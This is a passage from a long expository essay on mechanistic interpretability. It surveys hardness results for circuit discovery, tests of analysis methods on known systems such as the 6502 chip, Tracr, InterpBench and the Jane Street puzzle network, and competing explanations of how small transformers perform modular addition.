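In a broader study, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) distinguished circuits that match the network on one input from circuits that match it on every input. Both are hard to find when the circuit must be small. An investigator can check a proposed circuit for one input with a single run, but may have to try every input to check a circuit that is supposed to work on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains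 why some circuits look faithful in experiments and then fail on new data. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't remove the difficulty.

Some more modest goals are tractable. To find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input, an investigator can remove units one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. In the example, removing C first leaves the answer at "yes", and removing A next changes it. Putting A back gives the circuit of A and B, with A as the known breaking point. This method takes at most one run per unit, but the circuit it finds still includes B, which is unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated search method, which removes components whose loss has little effect, is suited to finding circuits of this kind and is unlikely to find the smallest. They leave open whether there is a tractable way to find a minimal circuit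 of unrestricted size.

Another tractable task is to find units that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another. Researchers can also test whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of units from a short list, which matters for studies of self-repair. A list of 20 units has about a million combinations, but a list of 100 has about 10³⁰.

A method can count as tractable and still be too slow to use. This is true of a method whose number of steps grows as the cube of a network's size, which would take 10³⁶ steps for a network with a trillion weights. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30 billion years to finish.

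### Guarantees about every input

Engineers often want a guarantee that a network will never do a certain thing, and checking such a claim is called verification. The problem is hard even for small, transparent networks built from the max(0, …) units described earlier, which engineers call ReLUs. Take a list of conditions on some switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". The unit

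v = max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

is 1 when a setting breaks this condition and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each of m conditions, let the output be

y = 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

The output is 1 exactly when the dial setting satisfies every condition. Deciding whether the output can ever reach 1 is therefore the same as deciding whether all the conditions can be satisfied at once. This is satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem. The argument also works for dials that can take any value from 0 to 1, if the designer subtracts x − max(0, 2x − 1) from the output for each dial x. The subtraction leaves the output unchanged when x is 0 or 1 and lowers it for every value in between.

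Anyone can read the exact meaning of each unit in this network off its weights. An investigator could explain every unit and connection and still have no quick way to tell whether the output ever reaches 1. Explaining all of a network's parts is therefore not always enough to answer every question about its behaviour.

A related problem is to find a small part of an input that determines the network's answer whatever the rest contains, such as a patch of a photograph that guarantees the label "cat". *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard it is to answer questions about inputs for multi-layer networks and for simpler models. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened the earlier results by proving that finding such a part remains hard even in a network with only one middle layer.

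### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no tractable method handles every network, and the proofs use networks designed to encode hard puzzles. Trained networks may be easier to analyze. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many practical cases well. Adolfi and colleagues point out that finding a small circuit for a single input can be converted into a satisfiability problem, so those solvers might help.

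They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume anything better. They accept that training could produce helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Different search methods often return different circuits for the same task, and circuits that seem to work often turn out to be unfaithful or larger than necessary. These failures fit the theory, but they could also come from crude search methods, or from several circuits fitting one behaviour equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for automated methods with provable guarantees.

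The same difficulty affects the study of brains. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that working out neural circuits, even approximately, would remain hard if many of the practical obstacles disappeared. Their proofs concern abstract networks, not recordings from any animal. Researchers have far better access to artificial networks than to brains, which is a large practical advantage but does not change the theorem. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this access makes each experiment possible but does not make the search short.

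### Questions that no method can always answer

No general method can answer certain questions about programs, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

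The two results are linked because any program P can be turned into a new program that prints "hello" exactly when P stops. The new program runs P silently and then prints "hello". A method that could always tell whether a program prints "hello" would therefore also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to a fixed network. A network with 100 on/off inputs always finishes after the same number of steps, and an investigator could settle any question about its behaviour by trying every possible input. Such questions are therefore decidable, but this method is impractical because it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion inputs a second. A language model that keeps reading back its own text comes closer to the systems the theorem covers, because an idealised version with unlimited text could carry out any program. Real models, however, have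 limits on text and running time.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only methods that work for every program. Programmers regularly prove that a particular program has a particular property. And since the theorem is about programs, it is hardly a reason to think that networks are not programs.

### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to learn their outcome is to carry out every step. The minute hand of a clock is reducible, because its position a million minutes after the hour is just the remainder when a million is divided by 60, which is 40. Wolfram's best-known contrasting example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when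 it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the central column looks random, and no one has found a formula that gives its millionth entry without working through the steps, or proved that no such formula exists.

*The limited upside of interpretability* extends the idea to future AI systems by analogy with ecosystems. According to the essay, advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict what one will do in an environment is to run it there, and data from inside the model would provide no shortcut. This is a conjecture about systems that did not exist when the essay appeared, and its main support is the difficulty of predicting living things. The essay also says, though, that a detailed causal understanding may be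 possible with enough time and computing power.

Several commenters thought the conclusion went too far. One pointed out that the same reasoning would make people unpredictable, although we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. Another noted that nobody can say which moves the chess and Go program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can say that it will probably win. Rough knowledge of a model might likewise be enough to tell whether it is deceiving its users. A third commenter objected that "irreducible" treats predictability as a yes-or-no property, when it is a matter of degree.

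The essay replies that broad predictions are possible but limited in scope, and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A sympathetic commenter added that harm could arise from how a system and its surroundings affect each other over time, which inspecting the system alone would miss. This is a serious problem for safety guarantees about any software that acts in the world, however readable its code.

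Irreducibility also does not prevent explanation. The description of Rule 30 above is complete and accounts for the colour of every cell, but someone who knows it still cannot work out a later row without computing the rows before it. Beckage and colleagues, the ecologists whose definition the essay uses, note that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour afterwards even when they could not have predicted it.

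### Programs that nobody can read

A network might contain a program and still be unreadable, despite what the comparison with compiled code suggests. Programmers can deliberately make a program unreadable without changing what it does, a practice called obfuscation. For example, a program can also test whether exactly one of two switches is on by writing the number 6 in binary as 0110, dropping x₁ + 2x₂ digits from the right, and reporting the last digit that remains. This gives the correct answers for the four settings, 0, 1, 1 and 0, although no variable holds how many switches are on and no step compares the switches.

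A patient reader can still work out this trick, but cryptographers have much stronger methods. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed, under widely accepted assumptions, how to scramble any two programs of equal size and identical behaviour so that no feasible computation can determine which original produced which scrambled version. The counting and comparing networks behave identically when the switches are only on or off. If someone scrambled one of them this way, an investigator could run the result and record every step, but could not discover whether the original counted or compared.

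Nobody designs training to conceal anything, so there is little reason to expect cryptographic scrambling in an ordinary trained network. But training usually doesn't reward legibility either. The program view therefore depends on two claims, that networks contain algorithms and that training tends to leave those algorithms in a form investigators can recover.

### Which results bear on the dispute

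The difficulty of finding small circuits favours neither view. The networks in the hardness proofs are built from simple logical parts, so they are about as program-like as a network can be, and similar barriers apply to models of brains. Rice's theorem and irreducibility are also neutral, since they apply even to systems whose rules people know completely. All of these results count against any promise to predict everything a system will do.

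The argument from length comes closest to distinguishing the two views, which disagree about whether a network's complexity comes in reusable parts. If researchers could replace large parts of a trained model with short summaries that still worked when combined, that would favour the program view, whereas if every summary needed a growing list of exceptions that depended on the rest of the network, that would favour the brain view. No theorem determines which of these is true of trained networks.

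## Tests of the methods on systems whose workings are known

Experiments could settle what the theorems leave open, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If researchers search a network and find no program, either it contains none or their methods can't find it. To tell which, researchers can test the same methods on a system that people already understand completely and check whether the methods recover the known explanation.

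In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists using their methods to study a radio. He was following a schoolteacher's advice to try a method first on a problem with a known answer. His biologists know nothing of electronics. They buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time. If removing a wire stops the music, they call that wire important. They end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and every effect of removal, which would let them replace a part that had visibly burnt out. But Lazebnik's old radio also had adjustable parts, and if several were set wrongly, the fault would not show in their appearance or connections. He argued that an engineer could fix it because engineers share an exact, quantitative notation for what each part does.

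### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

Fifteen years later, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) carried out a real version of the test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring map and a perfect recording, which neuroscientists can only wish for. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

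Engineering students learn that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a unit that adds them. The adding unit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording began with lesions, which correspond to ablations in a neural network. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game.

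| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two of the three games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All three games still start | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be naive to conclude that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". Suppose that before showing its first picture, one game adds only 1 and 2 (01 and 10 in binary), while another adds 1 and 1. Only the second sum requires carrying a digit, so a break in the carrying circuit stops only the second game. The lesion shows that the game needs this part, but not that the part carries digits.

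The recordings were misleading too. Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it responds to different stimuli. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the dot last drawn on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, but none of the five whose curves they showed had any direct role in setting brightness. Their activity probably just differed between stages of the game.

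When Jonas and Kording compared 64 transistors on a chip, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated all the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Brain recordings show the same pattern, and researchers often hope to learn from it how cells interact. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical test for influence between regions, got some connections right and missed others. It detected that the registers, a set of small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in the game Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

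Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which summarises many signals with a few. They compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip's operation, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers or follows an instruction.

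### What the failure implies

The 6502 literally runs programs, yet the methods did not reveal how it works. So if they fail in the same way on a brain or a trained network, that failure is not evidence that the brain or network is unlike a program. It would be evidence only if the methods usually succeeded on programs. The chip also tolerates a good deal of damage for a conventional computer, since about 45 per cent of its transistors could each fail without stopping any game from starting.

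A chip's brain-like recordings don't show that brains work like chips. Jonas and Kording point out that a neuron typically has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, that brains do far more in parallel, and that evolution works very differently from a small design team. They warn against generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to think that the methods would work better on brains.

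A chip also differs from a network in that its program is stored separately. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's own memory, and the transistors only carry them out, so studying the transistors could not have revealed them. Olah compares a network's weights to the instructions. Investigators may therefore learn more from ablating part of a network than from disabling a transistor, and the chip experiment may understate what such methods can achieve on networks.

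Jonas and Kording suggest several ways they could have done better. They used only the three games, each of which engages many functions at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, they would have learned more from the lesions. Better hypotheses would have helped even more, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They also wanted analysis methods that search for hierarchy. They criticize current approaches but do not claim that a processor is beyond a neuroscientist's understanding.

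Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers studying networks to state which operation a part performs, then work out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave the same. If the carrying circuit works as hypothesized, breaking it should leave 1 + 2 correct but turn 1 + 1 into 0. Breaking a transistor that only supplied power to the adder would spoil both sums. Researchers could therefore tell the two roles apart by checking both sums, but not by checking only whether the game starts.

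### Networks with a planted program

For neural networks, researchers can build a test system that works the way they choose. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares earlier interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without any familiar object to point it at.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One program might compute, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "xaxx" it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. An investigator who receives only the weights should be able to find the marking step and the averaging head, and anyone can check the investigator's answer against the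 program.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, automated the search. They compiled a large collection of programs and trained a second network to recover the programs from the weights. That network reproduced over 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of its answers were functionally equivalent to the originals. This is decompilation as proponents of the program view mean it, but the conditions were very favourable, because most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and its features do not share directions through superposition.

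Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test systems for *InterpBench* by training transformers to carry out known programs, with parts of each network assigned to parts of its program. The training method swaps activations between inputs. For example, the two-line program for the switch problem outputs 1 when one switch is on. If its count is replaced with the value 2 from a run with both switches on, the output should change to 0. Training penalises the network whenever the corresponding swap, in the part assigned to the count, does not have this effect.

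An earlier form of this training never swapped the values of parts with no assigned role, so those parts could take over some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues swapped these values as well and penalised any change in the output. The resulting networks had weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. However, some outputs changed when the researchers set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping their values. They note that this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test.

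### How much of a planted circuit the methods recover

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on the main 16 of InterpBench's 86 networks. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and discards those that hardly matter, did significantly better than three of the others. The fourth, a refined version of attribution patching, did as well as ACDC. Attribution patching is a faster technique that estimates the effect of every connection from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. The refined version averages the gradients over several intermediate inputs.

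In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The usual score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Across all possible cut-offs, the median score was 0.979 for ACDC and 0.975 for refined attribution patching. The results were much worse when Tan and colleagues allowed each method to select no more connections than the true circuit contains.

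| Method | Share of selected connections that were correct | Share of true connections found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| Attribution patching | 60% | 59% |
| Refined attribution patching | 58% | 58% |
| Learned selection of connections | 50% | 47% |

These are medians over the 16 networks. The two kinds of score can differ so much because true connections are rare. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 connections belong to the circuit, and true and false connections alternate in a method's top 30. Each true connection then ranks below only seven or eight of the 247 false ones on average, so the method scores about 0.97 even though only about half of its top 15 are correct.

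Connections that act together cause some of the difficulty. If either of two connections is enough to carry a signal, removing one changes nothing, and a method that scores each connection separately may rate both as useless. A method that removes connections one after another discards the first and keeps the second, so it recovers only half of the mechanism. Self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for a removed part, creates a similar problem.

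The comparison also reveals a weakness in the standard test for real models, where nobody knows the true circuit. Researchers then measure how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define this faithfulness score as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right answer, and "nothing" is the network with every part ablated. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points, the circuit by 3 and the fully ablated network by 0, then f is 0.75. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, learned selection came second of eight methods at keeping the circuit's behaviour close to the model's, yet half of its choices were wrong when it had to match the true circuit's size. *CircuitKIT* adds that the score depends on what replaces the ablated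 activations, whether zero, an average or a value from another input, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026).

A circuit can preserve a network's behaviour and still be the wrong explanation of it, even when the network was trained to contain one particular circuit. This weakens one possible test of the brain view, which is whether several incompatible explanations fit the same network. Finding several circuits with similar faithfulness scores in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no definite mechanism.

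Mueller and colleagues mostly used real language models, with one planted circuit for comparison. They also tested methods for finding variables inside activations. The best was distributed alignment search, in which the researcher names a variable in advance and the method looks for directions whose values can be swapped with the predicted effect. Features from sparse autoencoders, which receive no such guidance, were no better than single neurons. This fits Jonas and Kording's remark that it helps to know there is an adder to look for. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries in a later contest improved results on the same benchmark by combining several circuit-finding methods and by allowing nonlinear functions in the search for variables.

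### A network built as a puzzle

People can sometimes recover far more than these automated methods do. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network that the trading firm Jane Street built by hand and published with all its weights. The network outputs 0 for nearly every text, and the challenge was to find out what it does. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), by one solver, reports that the network has 2,721 layers.

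A university student called Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so training could not have produced them. He started at the end. The last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each pair, with d as the difference, they computed

max(0, d − 1) − 2max(0, d) + max(0, d + 1)

which is 1 when d is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. The final unit added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave 1 only if all the numbers matched.

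The rest was much harder. Alex spent hours looking for readable circuits, then converted the network into a system of equations and ran a solver, which did not finish. Many units just copied a value forward. He merged these and other duplicates, which cut the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. A satisfiability solver later reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but could not reduce it further.

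Alex then asked what kind of function a puzzle-maker would choose to defeat such a search. A natural candidate was a hash function, which turns a text into a short code and is very hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and common hash functions work in repeated blocks. He fed some texts to the network, computed several standard hashes of the same texts, and found that the activations near the end matched one of them, MD5.

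The network agreed with MD5 on a few texts, but it gave the wrong code for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. This explanation is about as complete as an explanation of a network can be, and it revealed a mistake that Jane Street, which designed the network, had not known about.

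It still did not give him the text that produces a 1, so he had to try pairs of English words until one had the right hash. As with the satisfiability network, knowing what every part did was not enough to answer every question about the output. Alex's success is good evidence that people can decompile a large network, but he relied on clues he would not have had with a trained network, including whole-number weights and the knowledge that someone had designed a solvable puzzle.

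### Planted and learned mechanisms

An earlier pair of challenges used networks produced by ordinary training. The researcher Stephen Casper trained an image network and a transformer on labels that followed hidden rules, and asked others to work out the rules and how the networks applied them. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* presents one team's solutions and reports that the answer for the image network was confirmed as correct. The person who sets such a puzzle knows the rule behind the labels but doesn't choose how the trained network applies it, so a correct rule is only part of an explanation.

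Planted mechanisms are probably tidier than learned ones. Each InterpBench network does a single small task, whereas a language model does a great many with the same weights. The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of its networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. When they tried to plant 30 further programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce the program's behaviour. The *Tracr* paper concedes that researchers will probably never compile a full language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

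*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a compromise between using a more realistic model and knowing its exact circuit. The researchers attach small trainable modules to a real language model and teach it a new behaviour, but let examples of that behaviour change only a chosen set of units in those modules. The circuit for the behaviour should then lie within that set, which they check by ablating the set. They know where the circuit must be, but not which units in the set belong to it.

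Failure on a planted circuit is stronger evidence about a method than success. A method that misses 40 per cent of the connections in a tiny network with one task is unlikely to give a complete account of a language model. A method that found them all would show that it can recover a definite mechanism where one exists, but these networks are built to contain one, and the dispute is over whether ordinary training produces one.

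## Small networks that researchers have tried to explain completely

Ordinary training sometimes produces a mechanism that people can work out. The best-known example is a small transformer that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The number at which the count starts again is called the modulus, and for a clock it is 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this transformer to add with a modulus of 113.

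Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon gave the right answers for those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". To explain the jump, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes.

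### Adding by rotation

The network places each number on several circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and the middle layer then combine two numbers, a and b, according to identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

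The last set of weights gives every possible answer c a score:

- cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score peaks at the right answer, where the angle is zero or a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 lies at 300°, with coordinates 0.5 and −0.87, and the number 3 lies at 90°, with coordinates 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 1 o'clock, which lies at 30°.

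The right answer scores 1, but the neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, widens the gap between the scores.

| Candidate answer | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

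If the 113 numbers were placed on a single circle of frequency 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. The trained network mainly used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

### Evidence for the circles

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies throughout the network. The weights from the middle layer to the output consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

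They then changed the network to test their explanation. When they replaced the activations of those 433 units with the values from the formulas, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly hurt performance. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was noise, unlike the long tail of useful heuristics that the Google DeepMind team describes.

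Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to study the network before its accuracy jumped, by measuring how much it relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, so nobody could have seen this growth from the network's answers alone. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

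Even so, the account had gaps. The replacement test left the other 79 units unchanged, and it was unclear how units that compute max(0, …) produce products of sines and cosines.

### Clocks and pizzas

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks trained on the same examples can add in different ways. The researchers used a modulus of 59 and called the method above the "clock". In one network, they fixed the attention heads to give every position equal weight. This network still placed numbers on circles, but it worked with the point halfway between the two numbers it was adding.

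On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 all make 1. The halfway points for 0 and 1 and for 10 and 3 lie in the direction of 15°, and the one for 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All three are therefore on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, so the network only has to work out which slice contains the halfway point. The formulas for the score of an answer c differ by one factor:

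- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the halfway point's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. Both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 put the halfway point at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10, so the pizza method can't distinguish them with only one circle. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

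Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the network's confidence depended on the difference between the two numbers. It did in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of that network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network answered 33 per cent of the sums correctly with one circle and 91 per cent with three. A network with ordinary attention behaved as if it used the clock method and answered every sum correctly with three circles.

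Changing the strength of attention switched networks abruptly from one method to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock method. Some networks probably used both methods in parallel. These findings are compatible with the program view, as are the counting and comparing networks for two switches.

Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others placed numbers along a line or a twisting curve, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. Many of the networks that failed the test for circles may still have used a related method, because the test was strict and would reject a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction. Even so, an explanation of one network did not automatically apply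 to the next one trained on the same task.

### Disputed and revised explanations

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set of numbers, called a coset, and only 10 is in both sets.

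A unit that follows a wave can do something similar. With a modulus of 66 and a frequency of 11, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the unit responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly within the 67 numbers. The unit then responds almost equally to a family of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Units with other frequencies respond to other families, and the right answer is the number that gets the most support from all the units combined.

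McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies this takes. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer will score higher than every other answer by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of a million, their formula gives 12. In experiments with networks of one to four layers, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the theory predicted. In many of these networks, they could replace units with fitted waves and keep accuracy at 100 per cent, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

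Clocks and pizzas can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description, as Marr's levels would suggest. A general account covers both, but working out which sums a network answers with the least confidence still requires knowing which version it uses.

Researchers disagreed more seriously about networks trained on other kinds of combination, such as combining two shuffles of a few cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the idea of rotation, proposing that a network represents each shuffle as a table of numbers and multiplies the tables together. In 2024, as McCracken and colleagues recount, Dashiell Stander and colleagues re-examined networks trained under identical conditions and concluded instead that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets, for example by which card ends up on top.

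Two careful teams had reached explanations that were not equivalent, and the later team said the earlier one was wrong. The disagreement seems to count against the program view, though it may show only that a plausible explanation can pass many tests. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on all operations of this kind, which mathematicians call groups. They tested only modular addition themselves and relied on Stander's results for shuffles, so the many groups in between have yet to be tested.

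The apparent disorder in networks trained on modular multiplication came from the method of analysis. Earlier work had found that these networks used nearly all the possible frequencies, which suggested a less readable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern becomes simple if the numbers are first put in a different order. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, the product of 2 and 6 corresponds to 3⁵, which leaves 5. The network multiplies by adding these exponents on circles. In the usual order, the code looks widely spread, and a researcher might have taken that as support for the view that networks are more like brains.

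Researchers still have open questions about how networks do modular addition. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, cuts the number of frequencies the network uses from about half the modulus to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also don't know how many units each frequency needs, and they think the field must answer this second question before it can claim to understand the task fully.

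### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for disagreement more systematically. They trained networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two middle layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that gave the right answers with everything else removed, then labeled each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Then they started with an algorithm and looked for units that matched its steps when they swapped values between inputs. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both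 fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each middle layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

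The comparing network for two switches helps to explain such numbers. Its middle unit g₁ is 1 when only the first switch is on, g₂ is 1 when only the second is on, and the output is g₁ + g₂. An investigator could label the output "at least one middle unit is on" or "exactly one middle unit is on". Both labels fit every setting of the switches, because g₁ and g₂ are never on together. Forcing both to 1 does not settle the question, because the output is then 2, which is neither yes nor no. The formula g₁ + g₂ describes every case correctly, so the ambiguity arises only when the investigator translates the sum into logic.

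Many of the circuits also passed because the test was lenient. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, even if it left out units that contribute to the answers in the whole network. Any network with redundant parts will contain many such circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. A pragmatist could say that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so having several is no problem. Researchers defended distributed alignment search, the guided method for finding variables inside activations, in this way when critics argued that it could work through normally dormant pathways. Another reply is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving any part out. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. Finally, it may be unreasonable to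 expect a unique explanation, since classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

These counts fit the brain view, but only under tests that let an explanation leave out much of the network. They would be much stronger evidence if the explanations still did equally well when each had to account for the whole network's behaviour.

### A numerical test of understanding

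In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks, together with a test of this more demanding kind. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and are all trained on simple tasks. ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

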